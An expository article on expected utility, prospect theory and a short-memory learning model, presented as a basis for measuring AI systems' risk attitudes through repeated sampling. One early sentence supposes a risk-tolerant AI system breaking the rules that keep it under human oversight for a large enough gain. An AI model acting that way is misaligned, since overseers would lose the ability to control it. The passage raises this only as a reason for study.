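# Expected utility and prospect theory in the sampled choices of AI systems

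## Risk attitudes and how they are read from choices

A risk attitude is a chooser's tendency to accept or avoid uncertainty about what an option will pay. Researchers usually infer it from choices between gambles. A gamble is any option that pays stated amounts with stated probabilities, also called a "prospect" or "lottery" in the technical literature. For most of the subject's history researchers studied people's choices, but they now give the same choices to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and software agents. Because a model can give different answers to the same question, researchers ask it many times and count the answers.

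Researchers have practical reasons to measure the risk attitudes of AI systems. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, point out that an AI agent serves its user badly if it takes more or less risk with the user's money than the user would want. They add that a risk-tolerant system might break the rules that keep it under human oversight if the possible gain were large enough. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, consider medical triage and investment, where a model must turn a judgment of danger into an action. A model that misjudges the danger and a model that judges it correctly but accepts the risk can make the same bad decision, and ordinary performance tests do not distinguish between them. Mikaelson's group acknowledges that it is still unclear how well answers about lotteries predict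 behavior in such settings.

### Expected utility and the certainty equivalent

*RPS(1) preferences* (Perepelitsa, 2019) gives the example of a choice between $100 for sure and a coin flip that pays $200 or nothing. The flip's expected value, its average payoff over many plays, is 0.5 × $200 + 0.5 × $0 = $100. This equals the sure amount, but a chooser may still prefer one option. The flip's certainty equivalent is the sure amount that the chooser values as much as the flip. If it is $75, the chooser is risk averse, because they would give up $25 of expected value to avoid the uncertainty. A certainty equivalent of $100 means the chooser is risk neutral, and anything above $100 means they are risk seeking.

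Expected utility is the oldest explanation of such differences. Starmer (2000), in *Developments in Non-Expected Utility Theory*, traces it to Daniel Bernoulli, who in 1738 considered a game in which someone flips a coin until it lands heads and the player receives $2ⁿ if that happens on flip n. The expected value of the game is infinite, yet Bernoulli thought that most people would pay only a small sum to play. He proposed that people attach a utility u(x) to each amount x and value a gamble by the probability-weighted average of those utilities:

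V = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

A chooser is risk averse if utility rises more and more slowly as the amount grows. For example, if u(x) = √x, a coin flip for $200 or nothing has an expected utility of 0.5 × √200, or about 7.07. A certain $50 has the same utility, so the coin flip's certainty equivalent is $50.

The theory became standard in economics after John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1947 that it follows from a few conditions on preferences. Starmer's version has three. Ordering means that the chooser can rank any two gambles and the rankings never run in a circle. Continuity means that if one gamble ranks above a second and the second above a third, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. Independence means that mixing each of two gambles with the same chance of a third does not change their ranking. A chooser who meets all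 three conditions behaves as if maximising expected utility for some utility function u.

A person may turn down a long shot at a fortune because they dislike uncertainty or because a fortune would be of little use to them. The curve of the utility function u reflects both motives without distinguishing them. Mikaelson and colleagues note that their measurements of language models do not distinguish them either.

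People break independence more reliably than any other condition. Many people prefer $3,000 for sure to an 80% chance of $4,000, but also prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second pair is the first with every probability of winning divided by four. With u(0) set to 0, the first preference requires u(3,000) > 0.8u(4,000). Dividing both sides by four gives 0.25u(3,000) > 0.2u(4,000), but the second preference requires the opposite, so no utility function can produce both choices.

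### Prospect theory

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman built prospect theory to describe what people do, including choices like these. It makes two main changes. People value gains and losses from a reference point, usually their present position, instead of final wealth. And they weight each payoff by a distorted version of its probability. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave the version that most later work uses, with this value function:

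v(x) = x^0.88 for gains, and v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses

The exponent 0.88 represents diminishing sensitivity, meaning that the step from $0 to $100 matters more than the step from $1,000 to $1,100. The same holds for losses. The factor 2.25 represents loss aversion. The median participant accepted an even chance of losing $100 or winning a larger sum only if that sum was at least $202. Later estimates of the factor are somewhat lower. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) cites a recent meta-analysis that puts it at about 1.96.

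For a gamble with a single payoff x at probability p, the theory multiplies v(x) by a decision weight w(p):

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ), with γ = 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses

The weighting function w is steep near 0 and near 1 and flatter in between, so people overweight small probabilities and underweight moderate and large ones. When a gamble has several possible gains, the weight on each is w(the chance of getting at least that much) minus w(the chance of getting more). This cumulative scheme prevents the theory from ranking a gamble above one that is plainly better, which the original 1979 version could do.

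For example, a 5% chance of $100 has an expected value of $5. Under these formulas, the decision weight w(0.05) is about 0.132, so the 5% chance counts as if it were about 13%. The value of $100 is 100^0.88, or about 57.5, so the gamble's value is 0.132 × 57.5, or about 7.6. A sure amount of 7.6^(1/0.88), or about $10, has the same value, so a chooser who follows the formulas would pay up to about $10 for the gamble, twice its expected value.

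The same weights account for the choices between $3,000 and $4,000. In the first choice, the 80% chance of $4,000 counts as only 61%, which is low enough to make the sure $3,000 more attractive. In the second, the 20% chance of $4,000 counts as 26% and the 25% chance of $3,000 counts as 29%. These weights are so close that the larger prize makes the $4,000 gamble more attractive.

The formulas, applied to high and low probabilities of gain and loss, produce what Tversky and Kahneman call the fourfold pattern. *Risk Attitudes and Decision Weights* (Tversky and Wakker, 1995) illustrates it with four medians from the 1992 experiment, shown here beside the formulas' values.

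| Gamble | Expected value | Certainty equivalent by formula | Median in the experiment | Attitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance to win $100 | $5 | $10 | $14 | risk seeking |
| 95% chance to win $100 | $95 | $77 | $78 | risk averse |
| 5% chance to lose $100 | −$5 | −$8 | −$8 | risk averse |
| 95% chance to lose $100 | −$95 | −$83 | −$84 | risk seeking |

The two low-probability rows match the familiar behaviour of buying lottery tickets and paying more than the expected loss for insurance. In the last row, people facing a probable loss gamble on the small chance of avoiding it. Loss aversion does not affect these results, because the factor 2.25 multiplies both the gamble and the sure loss and cancels. The fit is close except for the 5% gain, where participants valued the gamble more than the formula gives. The formula uses only a few parameters to summarise 56 gambles, so it cannot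 fit every one.

In the 1940s and 1950s, economists tried to explain the pattern by bending the utility function rather than distorting probabilities. Tversky and Wakker reject this explanation because the pattern appears across a wide range of payoffs, whereas a bend in the utility curve occurs at particular amounts of money.

The experimenter's choice of gambles therefore matters a good deal. Under the 1992 formulas, the coin flip for $200 has a certainty equivalent of about $75, close to the participants' median of $76. An expected-utility chooser with u(x) = x^0.7 also values the flip at about $75, so that gamble alone can't distinguish this chooser from a prospect-theory one. The two differ on a 5% chance of $100, which the prospect-theory chooser values at $10 and the expected-utility chooser at about $1.40. Mikaelson and colleagues used only even odds, and they list this among the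 limits of their benchmark.

### Why the same chooser gives different answers

Both theories, as stated so far, are deterministic. Each gives a gamble one value, and the chooser always takes the option with the higher value. People's choices are less consistent. Stott, in *Cumulative Prospect Theory's Functional Menagerie*, describes a 1951 experiment in which Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee repeatedly offered participants the same small gambles. One participant could win a prize with probability 0.33 or lose 5 cents otherwise. He always refused when the prize was 7 cents, always accepted when it was 16 cents, and in between accepted more often as the prize rose. Across eight studies that repeated questions, Stott found that people typically reversed their choice 10% to 30% of the time.

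Tversky and Kahneman found the same noise in their data. They inferred certainty equivalents from the choices of 25 graduate students instead of asking the students to name them. A computer showed each gamble beside seven sure amounts, the student chose between the gamble and each amount, and a second, finer set of amounts narrowed the range. The software rejected answers that contradicted earlier ones. Still, when six of the gambles were repeated in a later session, the two sets of certainty equivalents correlated at only 0.55 on average.

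A theory of value therefore needs a choice function, a rule that turns the values of two options into a probability of choosing each. One such rule assumes that the chooser knows which option is better but picks the other by mistake a constant fraction of the time. Under the logit rule, errors are common when the two values are close and rare when they are far apart, which looks more like the behavior of Mosteller and Nogee's participant. A rule due to the psychologist Duncan Luce uses the ratio of the values, so in its simplest form, options worth 60 and 40 are chosen 60% and 40% of the time. Stott tried 256 combinations of value function, weighting function and choice function on people's choices, and found that the best form for one component depended on the forms assumed for the others. An estimate of someone's risk attitude therefore depends partly on which choice function is assumed.

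Three terms help separate noise from preference. The choice probability is the fixed chance that a chooser picks an option in a given situation. The choice frequency is the share of observed answers that pick the option, and it is used to estimate that chance. The modal choice is the option picked more often. Suppose a system picks the sure $100 over the coin flip with a choice probability of 0.6. Ten answers might contain five sure picks, or eight. A thousand answers will contain close to 600, and the modal choice will almost certainly be the sure $100. Reporting only the modal choice would then leave out the roughly 400 answers that picked the coin flip.

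Tversky and Kahneman also write about modal choices, but they mean the choices of the majority in a group of people, whereas a language model's answers all come from one system. In one of their tests, 68% of 156 money managers chose one option in the first problem, and 77% chose one option in the second. Together, these two majority choices violate independence, but only 53% of the managers made both.

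### How a language model produces an answer

A language model continues a text, called the prompt, one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and for the Claude models it averages about 3.5 English characters, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. At each step the model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit. The software turns these scores into probabilities and draws the next token at random according to those probabilities.

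Temperature controls how random the draw is. Pozo Ramos explains in *temperature*, an entry in the programming site Real Python's glossary, that the software divides the logits by the temperature before converting them into probabilities. If "A" and "B" are the only possible tokens and have logits of 2 and 1, the model answers "A" 73% of the time at temperature 1, 88% at temperature 0.5 and 62% at temperature 2. Temperature changes how often the model answers "A" here, but not which answer is most common. The effect is less simple when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, since a different word early on can lead to a different conclusion.

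Experimenters cannot always control the temperature. Pozo Ramos reports that Anthropic's interface rejects any temperature other than 1.0 for models released after Claude Opus 4.6. Even at a temperature of zero, identical prompts can produce different answers, according to Anthropic's documentation.

The procedure for measuring a model's certainty equivalent is much like the 1992 one, but with each choice repeated. In their tests of stability, Mikaelson and colleagues offered models a 50% chance of 20 units of a made-up currency or a sure amount, from 5 to 15 units in steps of one. They put each of the eleven choices to the model 50 times at temperature 1.0. The certainty equivalent lies where the model goes from mostly taking the gamble to mostly taking the sure amount. Sun and colleagues repeated identical conditions 30 times in their tests of consistency, and reset the model's memory between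 trials so that no answer could influence the next.

Frequencies collected in this way may follow expected utility, prospect theory or something else, and the answer may depend on how much is sampled. Perepelitsa showed that a simple learner's choice frequencies resemble prospect theory when only its latest payoff guides the next choice, and agree with expected utility when its memory is very long. In that result, more sampling means that the learner sees more payoffs before it chooses. An observer who asks a language model the same question 1,000 times instead of 50, each time from a fresh start, collects more choices but shows the model nothing new.

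## A learner that remembers only its last payoff

The learner in Perepelitsa's result repeatedly chooses between the same two gambles and receives whatever the chosen one pays. It knows the expected utility of both from the start, so it learns nothing new about them from the payoffs, but the latest payoff still affects its next choice. Perepelitsa compares this to people who rush to buy flood insurance just after a historic flood and cancel it a few years later.

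Perepelitsa's short-memory rule is a simple kind of reinforcement learning, in which the payoff from an option changes how likely the learner is to pick that option again. Many such rules accumulate payoffs over the learner's whole history, but this one uses only the last k payoffs, where k is the memory span. With k = 1, a short calculation gives the learner's long-run behaviour.

### The rule

Call the gambles A and B, with expected utilities U_A and U_B. Each gamble has a pull on the learner, which Perepelitsa calls a stimulus. The pull of a gamble is its expected utility, plus the utility of the last payoff if the learner has just played that gamble. Suppose the learner has just played A and received x. Then:

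pull of A = U_A + u(x)

pull of B = U_B

The learner picks each gamble with a probability proportional to its pull:

chance of picking A next = (U_A + u(x)) / (U_A + U_B + u(x))

This is Luce's ratio rule, applied to pulls. It works only when the utilities are not negative, so losses need a different version.

Each payoff affects the learner's choice for one round before the next payoff replaces it, while the expected utilities keep their full weight in every round. Without the payoff term, the learner would pick A with probability U_A / (U_A + U_B), so its modal choice would always be the gamble with the higher expected utility. Every departure from expected utility in this model therefore comes from the remembered payoff.

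### From one pick to the long-run frequency

At the start of any round, the learner has just played either A or B. If we average over what the gamble might have paid, each of these two situations has a fixed chance of leading to the other. Mathematicians call such a system a two-state Markov chain. Write X for the random payoff of A, Y for that of B, and E for an average over possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. The chances of leaving each gamble for the other are:

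leave(A) = E[ U_B / (U_A + U_B + u(X)) ]

leave(B) = E[ U_A / (U_A + U_B + u(Y)) ]

The learner cannot leave A twice without returning to it in between. Over a long series of picks, it therefore switches from A to B as often as from B to A, give or take one switch. If f is the long-run share of picks that go to A, this means:

f × leave(A) = (1 − f) × leave(B)

f = leave(B) / (leave(A) + leave(B))

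The share settles at this value whichever gamble the learner plays first. Perepelitsa defines the learner's preference by it: the learner prefers A if it picks A more than half the time in the long run. By the formula, that happens exactly when leave(A) is smaller than leave(B), or written out:

E[ U_B / (U_A + U_B + u(X)) ] < E[ U_A / (U_A + U_B + u(Y)) ]

So the learner prefers the gamble that it is less likely to abandon after playing it.

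A preference in this sense is an observer's count of the learner's choices. The learner never ranks the gambles this way itself, and if asked which had the higher expected utility, it could give a different answer. Perepelitsa also suggests a reading for people who choose only once, in which they imagine having just played each gamble and ask which one they would be more willing to play again.

### The sure $100 and the coin flip

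With linear utility, u(x) = x, $100 for sure and a coin flip for $200 or nothing both have an expected utility of 100, so an expected-utility chooser is indifferent between them. Perepelitsa states that the short-memory learner prefers the sure $100, and the formula shows by how much. Three situations are possible after a pick.

| Last payoff | Pull of the sure $100 | Pull of the coin flip | Chance of picking the sure $100 next |
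|---|---|---|---|
| $100 from the sure option | 200 | 100 | 66.7% |
| $200 from the coin flip | 100 | 300 | 25% |
| $0 from the coin flip | 100 | 100 | 50% |

After taking the sure $100, the learner switches to the coin flip one time in three. After the coin flip, it switches to the sure option 25% or 50% of the time, depending on the result, for an average of 37.5%. In the long run, it therefore chooses the sure option 0.375 / (0.375 + 0.333), or 52.9%, of the time.

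The preference arises because each extra dollar of payoff adds less to the learner's chance of repeating its choice. That chance is 50% after a payoff of $0, 66.7% after $100, and 75% after $200. The learner is therefore less likely to repeat a coin flip between $0 and $200 than a sure $100. On average, it picks the sure option three times in a row before switching, and the coin flip about 2.7 times.

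The learner's choice frequency of 52.9% does not equal its choice probability in any of the three situations. An observer who sees the picks but not the payoffs might easily conclude that the learner chooses with a fixed, slightly uneven probability. Successive picks depend on each other, and the observer would need about 2,000 of them before the usual 95% margin of error is smaller than the gap between 52.9% and an even split.

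To find the coin flip's certainty equivalent, replace the sure $100 with a sure amount c and look for the value at which the learner picks each option half the time. The two chances of leaving must then be equal:

100 / (2c + 100) = ½ × c / (c + 300) + ½ × c / (c + 100)

The solution is about $91. The learner behaves as if it would give up $9 of expected value to avoid the uncertainty, although its utility function is linear.

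### What happens when every payoff rises by $100

Adding $100 to every payoff makes the choice one between a sure $200 and a coin flip for $300 or $100. A chooser who maximises expected utility with u(x) = x is again indifferent. The short-memory learner still leaves the sure option one time in three, but its average chance of leaving the coin flip falls from 37.5% to 34.3%, so its share of sure picks drops to 50.7%. The certainty equivalent of the new coin flip is about $195.80, so the discount for risk shrinks from $9 to a little over $4.

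The spread between the two results is still $200, but the pulls are larger, so the spread matters less and the discount shrinks. The learner's attitude to risk therefore depends on how far the payoffs are from zero. In expected utility theory, the zero of the utility scale is arbitrary and adding a constant to u changes no choice, but for this learner it changes how often each gamble is chosen and can change which one the learner prefers. Perepelitsa calls this a framing effect, because describing the same amounts from a different starting point can alter the choice.

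Prospect theory also gives zero a special role, as the reference point that separates gains from losses, but this is a basic assumption of the theory about how people see outcomes. In the short-memory rule, zero matters because a payoff of zero adds nothing to the learner's tendency to choose the gamble that produced it.

### A reversal of the Allais kind

Maurice Allais published the best-known challenge to the independence condition in 1953. Perepelitsa tests the short-memory rule against the same condition by giving the learner a choice between a sure amount and a gamble, then mixing each option with an 80% chance of nothing. If independence held, the learner's preference would stay the same, but it reverses when the amounts are slightly different from those in the coin-flip example.

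When the learner chooses between a sure $92.50 and a 50% chance of $200, it picks the sure amount 50.5% of the time. It prefers the sure amount because $92.50 is above the gamble's certainty equivalent of $91. Mixing both options with an 80% chance of nothing turns them into a 20% chance of $92.50 and a 10% chance of $200. The learner now picks the 20% chance of $92.50 only 49.7% of the time, so it prefers the 10% chance of $200. An expected-utility chooser that preferred the sure $92.50 would also prefer the 20% chance of $92.50.

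If payoffs had no effect, the learner would pick the option with the $200 prize 51.9% of the time in both pairs, because that option has the higher expected utility. In the first pair, the remembered payoffs lower that share by about 2.5 percentage points, which puts the sure amount ahead. In the second pair, they lower it by only about 1.6 points, so the option with the $200 prize stays ahead. The drop is smaller because both options in that pair usually pay nothing, and a payoff of nothing leaves the pulls unchanged.

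These margins are so small that an observer would need to count about 110,000 picks before the 95% margin of error was smaller than the gap between 49.7% and 50%. With linear utility, the reversal appears only if the sure amount is between about $91.00 and $93.70. Below that range the learner prefers the $200 prize in both pairs, and above it the learner prefers the smaller prize in both.

The human reversal, with prizes of $3,000 and $4,000, falls outside the range. With linear utility, the short-memory learner values an 80% chance of $4,000 at about $3,110 and so, unlike most people, prefers it to a sure $3,000. It also prefers a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000, so its preference doesn't reverse. Changing the utility function to u(x) = x^0.87 produces the human pattern, but the learner then makes the two choices most people make only 50.06% and 50.01% of the time. At x^0.85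 the pattern disappears, because the learner prefers the $3,000 prize both times. The rule can violate independence, but it doesn't explain why so many people do so with these prizes.

### Gains and losses

When payoffs can be negative, pulls can be too, and their ratio no longer gives a sensible probability. Perepelitsa (2019), in *A model of discrete choice based on reinforcement learning under short-term memory*, a sequel to the first paper, therefore uses an exponential version throughout. The learner picks each option with probability proportional to e^(S/d), where S is the option's pull and d is the noise scale. This is the logit rule, applied to pulls that change from round to round. If d is large, the learner picks almost at random, and if d is small, it nearly always takes the option with the stronger pull.

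Everything else stays the same, including the definition of preference. With linear utility, the chances of leaving each gamble become:

leave(A) = E[ 1 / (1 + e^((U_A − U_B + X)/d)) ]

leave(B) = E[ 1 / (1 + e^((U_B − U_A + Y)/d)) ]

With a noise scale of $100, the learner is risk averse for gains and risk seeking for losses. It picks a sure $100 over a coin flip for $200 or nothing 53.5% of the time, and the flip's certainty equivalent is about $93. When it must instead either lose $100 for sure or flip a coin to lose $200 or nothing, it picks the flip 51.4% of the time. This flip's certainty equivalent is about −$93, so the learner would accept a sure loss of at most $93 to avoid it, even though the flip loses $100 on average.

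Perepelitsa proves that this pattern is general. Lemma 1 in both papers says that, with linear utility, the certainty equivalent of a gamble that pays only gains is below its expected value, and the certainty equivalent of a gamble that pays only losses is above it. The proof compares the gamble with a sure amount c. Let m be the gamble's expected value. The chances of leaving are:

leave(gamble) = E[ 1 / (1 + e^((m + X − c)/d)) ]

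leave(sure amount) = 1 / (1 + e^((2c − m)/d))

As c rises, the first chance rises and the second falls, so the two are equal at exactly one value of c. That value is the certainty equivalent. To find out which side of m it lies on, set c equal to m. The two chances become E[g(X)] and g(m), where g is the function:

g(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(x/d))

For gains, g starts at one half and falls towards zero, more and more slowly, so its curve is convex. The average height of a convex curve at several points is at least its height at the average point (Jensen's inequality). E[g(X)] is therefore at least g(m), and strictly greater if the payoff is uncertain. This means the learner is more likely to leave the gamble than a sure amount equal to its expected value, so the certainty equivalent must be lower than m.

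For losses, g rises from one half towards one as the losses grow, and again flattens out. The curve is concave over this range, so Jensen's inequality runs the other way and the certainty equivalent lies above m. A gain makes the learner more likely to stay and a loss makes it more likely to leave, but in both cases the second $100 has less effect than the first.

The same proof works for the ratio version when the payoffs are gains, because its chance of leaving is also a convex function of the payoff. Lemma 1 covers only linear utility, but Perepelitsa also plots one example with a logarithmic utility function and gains and losses of up to a dollar. In that example, the learner is more risk averse for gains, and more risk tolerant for losses, than its own expected utilities imply.

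Earlier work had found related effects. Perepelitsa notes that the economist John Cross observed a similar asymmetry between gains and losses in a learning model in 1983. *Learning to deal with risk* describes simulations of two other families of learning rules choosing between options with the same average payoff but different spreads. It reports that the learners were risk-averse on average, more strongly for gains than for losses.

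Other learners become risk averse for a different reason. *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms* (Haupt and Narayanan, 2022) studies ε-greedy, a widely used algorithm that records the average payoff of each option over its whole history, usually picks the option with the best average, and occasionally picks at random. The algorithm chooses between a sure payoff of 0 and a bet that pays 1 or −1 with equal chances. As its random picks become rarer, its chance of choosing the sure payoff approaches 100%. If the bet starts badly, the algorithm avoids it and so collects few of the payoffs that could correct its low estimate.

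Haupt and Narayanan point out that adding a constant to every payoff has no effect on ε-greedy. If a fixed sum were subtracted to turn all its gains into losses, it would stay just as risk averse, while the short-memory learner would become risk seeking. An observer who sees a system prefer sure gains therefore learns little about how it chooses, and it would help to test the system with losses next.

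### Cycles and dominance

A chooser who gives each gamble one fixed value, as in expected utility theory and prospect theory, cannot prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The short-memory learner can. Take these three options, with linear utility and the ratio version of the rule:

- a sure $91.05
- a coin flip for $200 or nothing
- a 10% chance of $563.50 and a 90% chance of $48.50

The learner chooses the sure $91.05 over the coin flip, the coin flip over the third gamble, and the third gamble over the sure $91.05, each 50.02% of the time.

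The cycle is possible because the formula for leaving a gamble includes the rival's expected utility. The coin flip and the third gamble both have an expected value of $100. Against a sure amount, the third gamble does slightly better, with a certainty equivalent of about $91.12 compared with $91.00 for the coin flip. But when the two gambles are compared with each other, each has a rival with an expected utility of 100 instead of 91, and that small change is enough to put the coin flip ahead. Perepelitsa proves in general that such cycles exist in the exponential version.

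A cycle also means that no set of fixed values could reproduce the learner's frequencies through Luce's ratio rule, because fixed values always produce a consistent ranking. Perepelitsa avoids cycles by offering all the options at once and ranking them by the learner's long-run frequencies, though the ranking can depend on which options are offered.

The learner respects first-order stochastic dominance. One gamble dominates another if, for every amount, it gives at least as good a chance of paying that amount or more. For example, a coin flip for $210 or $10 dominates a coin flip for $200 or nothing. Perepelitsa proves the result for the ratio version in two steps. If A dominates B, then A has at least as high an expected utility, so U_B is no larger than U_A. A's payoffs also tend to be larger, so the average of 1 / (U_A + U_B + u(X)) over A's payoffs is no larger than the average over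 B's. Multiplying the two inequalities gives leave(A) ≤ leave(B). The learner therefore will not settle on a dominated gamble, however noisy its picks. The 1992 version of prospect theory also respects first-order stochastic dominance.

### How closely the learner resembles prospect theory

Perepelitsa claims only that the learner's preferences have similarities with those of prospect theory, and the sequel leaves it to others to test the model against experimental data. The resemblance is strongest in the treatment of gains and losses. If two gambles have the same expected value, the exponential version ranks them exactly as an expected-utility chooser with this utility function would:

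u*(x) = −1 / (1 + e^(x/d))

Its curve is S-shaped, much like prospect theory's value function. Both have a reference point at zero and diminishing sensitivity to gains and losses.

In prospect theory, people also overweight small probabilities, which makes them risk seeking for unlikely gains. Unlike them, a short-memory learner with linear utility is never risk seeking when a gamble pays only gains, because Lemma 1 applies however unlikely those gains are. In the ratio version, its certainty equivalent for a 5% chance of $100 is about $3.70, below the expected value of $5.

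Changing the noise scale does not remove the problem. In the exponential version, a noise scale of $30 gives the coin flip for $200 a certainty equivalent of $76, the same as the median in Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 experiment. The table compares the learner with that scale to the experiment's participants on six gambles.

| Gamble | Expected value | Short-memory learner | Median participant |
|---|---|---|---|
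| 5% chance to win $100 | $5 | $4 | $14 |
| 50% chance to win $200 | $100 | $76 | $76 |
| 95% chance to win $100 | $95 | $91 | $78 |
| 5% chance to lose $100 | −$5 | −$4 | −$8 |
| 50% chance to lose $200 | −$100 | −$76 | −$89 |
| 95% chance to lose $100 | −$95 | −$91 | −$84 |

The learner falls on the same side of the expected value as the median participant for the four gambles with high or even probabilities, but on the opposite side for the two with low probabilities. It therefore shows only two parts of the fourfold pattern. The two it misses are not an artefact of averaging across people, since 22 of the 25 participants showed the whole pattern individually. The learner's caution is also misplaced, since it gives up only $4 of expected value to avoid the small risk in a 95% chance of $100, while the median participant gave up $17.

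If utility is linear, the learner's certainty equivalents for losses exactly mirror those for gains at any noise scale. Tversky and Kahneman stress that prospect theory doesn't imply perfect reflection. In their data, risk aversion for probable gains was stronger than risk seeking for probable losses, as the two coin flips in the table show.

The learner also shows no loss aversion when it chooses between not betting and an even chance of winning or losing x. It leaves the bet with probability 1 / (1 + e^(x/d)) after a win and 1 / (1 + e^(−x/d)) after a loss. These probabilities add up to one, so it leaves the bet half the time on average. It also leaves the sure $0 half the time, because both options then have a pull of zero. It is therefore indifferent between betting and not betting, whatever the stakes. The median participant in the 1992 experiment, by contrast, wanted a possible gain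 about twice the possible loss.

The learner would be loss averse if its utility function were steeper for losses than for gains. That would be an added assumption, whereas risk aversion for gains and risk seeking for losses follow from the learner's short memory.

Perepelitsa extends the rule by giving the last payoff an adjustable weight. With a weight of zero, the learner most often chooses the gamble with the highest expected utility. When only the last payoff counts, the learner again behaves like an expected-utility chooser, but with its original utility function transformed into an S-shape. The rule violates independence only between these two extremes. A learner can therefore have an S-shaped utility function without violating expected utility.

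An insurance example shows how much the S-shape alone can change choices. A person may lose $2 of next year's income and can buy cover at a price equal to the expected loss. They can cover up to twice the loss, or take on extra risk in return for cash. An expected-utility chooser with an ordinary risk-averse utility function always buys full cover. Perepelitsa's model counts only the last payoff and treats any income below $4 as a loss. Depending on income and the probability of losing the $2, it selects full cover, double cover or the largest extra risk available, never an amount in between.

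## When longer memory leads to expected utility

A learner that remembers only its last payoff is easily swayed by luck. Luck matters less if the learner averages over many payoffs, and Perepelitsa argues that its preferences then approach those of an expected-utility chooser as the memory span k grows. At every k, the learner's preference is its long-run choice frequency. Watching a learner with k = 1 for a million rounds therefore gives a more precise estimate of that frequency but brings the learner no closer to expected utility.

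### The rule for any memory span

With a longer memory, the learner adds an average to each gamble's expected utility instead of a single payoff:

pull of A = U_A + average utility of A's payoffs in the last k rounds

pull of B = U_B + average utility of B's payoffs in the last k rounds

If the learner has not played a gamble in the last k rounds, that gamble's average counts as zero. The learner picks each gamble with a probability proportional to its pull, as before. Suppose k is 5, and in the last five rounds the learner took the sure $100 twice and the coin flip three times, winning $200, nothing and $200. With linear utility, the sure option has a pull of 100 + 100 = 200 and the flip has a pull of 100 + 133 = 233, so the learner has a 46% chance of taking the sure $100 next.

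As k grows, the law of large numbers takes over. The average of many independent payoffs from the same gamble is close to the gamble's expected value, and the same holds for their utilities. The pull of A therefore settles near U_A + U_A = 2U_A and the pull of B near 2U_B. Both pulls hardly change from one round to the next, and the learner picks A with a probability of about:

2U_A / (2U_A + 2U_B) = U_A / (U_A + U_B)

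This is above one half exactly when A has the higher expected utility. The cycles and Allais reversals of the learner with k = 1 disappear in the limit, because each gamble's pull no longer depends on which gamble it is compared with. The coin flip's certainty equivalent rises from $91 to $100.

Perepelitsa gives this argument informally. It holds only if the learner keeps trying both gambles, because an average over a few payoffs is unreliable however many rounds the memory covers. In the $100 example the learner does keep trying both, because the chance of picking either option never falls below 25%. The exponential version can be much slower. For example, a learner might choose between a sure $110 and a sure $100, with a noise scale of $5. Once its memory holds only rounds with the $100 option, that option has a pull of 200 and the other has a pull of 110. The limit still exists, but the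 chance of switching to the better option is then about one in 66 million per round, so even a memory of a million rounds is short for this learner.

### What the limit leaves random

An expected-utility chooser with linear utility, offered a sure $110 or the coin flip for $200 or nothing, takes the $110 every time. With unlimited memory, the short-memory rule takes it 110/210, or 52.4%, of the time. Adding $100 to every payoff lowers that share to 51.2%, although the difference in expected utility doesn't change. In the exponential version with a noise scale of $100, the share is 55% before and after the change. All these learners choose the option with higher expected utility more often, but how often they choose it depends on the choice function as well as on the gambles.

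The learner in Perepelitsa's first paper already knows the expected utilities, so it learns nothing new when its averages approach them over a long memory. A longer memory only removes the distortion that a short one introduces. Perepelitsa does not claim that the link between long-run learning and expected utility is new, and credits earlier authors including Cross.

### Starting biases

Perepelitsa's sequel is more general because it replaces the expected utility in each pull with a starting bias, which can be any fixed tendency to favour an option, such as a habit from childhood. With a long memory, the pull of each gamble becomes its starting bias plus its expected utility. The learner's preferences then agree with expected utility if the starting biases are all equal, or if they are proportional to the expected utilities.

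Without a condition like this, the result fails. Suppose gamble A has a starting bias of 5 and an expected utility of 1, while gamble B has a starting bias of 1 and an expected utility of 3. The pulls approach 6 and 4, so the learner picks A 60% of the time even though B has three times the expected utility. The bias does not fade with more experience, because the rule adds it to the average of the remembered payoffs, and an average does not grow with the number of payoffs in it.

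Perepelitsa's two conditions are sufficient but not necessary. If A's starting bias were 2 instead of 5, the pulls would be 3 and 4, and the learner would correctly prefer B. A bias reverses the ranking only if it outweighs the difference in expected utility. The case of equal biases is perhaps the most interesting, because this learner starts with no information about the gambles and still learns to rank them correctly from its payoffs alone.

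### The first step goes the wrong way

Remembering one more payoff can move the learner further from expected utility. In the $100 example, the learner picks the sure $100 in 52.9% of rounds at k = 1 and 53.3% at k = 2, although the two expected utilities imply a share of 50%. The share must eventually fall towards 50% as k grows, and by k = 100 it is about 50.1%.

The rise at k = 2 occurs because the result of a coin flip affects whether the learner flips again. After a win, the learner is likely to flip again, and the new result joins the win in memory and tends to bring the average down. After a payoff of nothing, the learner is more likely to take the sure $100, so the zero stays in memory longer without another flip to average it with. Over all rounds in which the learner remembers at least one flip, its average for the flip is about $97, although the true expected value is $100. This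 cannot happen with k = 1, because every new payoff replaces the old one.

The same dependence complicates the mathematics. For k = 1, the two-state Markov chain can describe the learner by its last choice and average over the payoff. For k = 2 or more, each payoff influences several choices in a row, so the chain must track both the remembered choices and their payoffs. The appendix to Perepelitsa's sequel tracks only the last k choices and redraws their payoffs at random each round. But when the learner has just flipped the coin twice in a row, the earlier flip was a win 58% of the time, because winning made the second flip more likely. The appendix's formula would therefore give a share of 52.9% at k = 2 instead of 53.3%. Adding the payoffs to the chain corrects the error, and the frequencies still settle at fixed values for gambles with a finite number of possible payoffs. The argument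 about long memory does not rely on the faulty formula.

### Learners that count losses more than gains

Perepelitsa's learner gives every remembered payoff the same weight, unlike the learners in *Reference Points and Learning* (Beggs, 2021). Each of these learners estimates a gamble's value, V, and uses the estimate as a reference point. It raises V after a payoff above V and lowers it after a payoff below V. The adjustments shrink over time, for example in proportion to 1/t in round t, so no single payoff has much effect on V in the long run. If gains and losses relative to V have equal weight, V settles at the expected value.

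Suppose instead that a disappointing payoff moves the estimate twice as far as an equally large pleasant surprise. For the coin flip between $200 and nothing, V stops drifting when the two effects balance:

½ × (200 − V) = ½ × 2 × V

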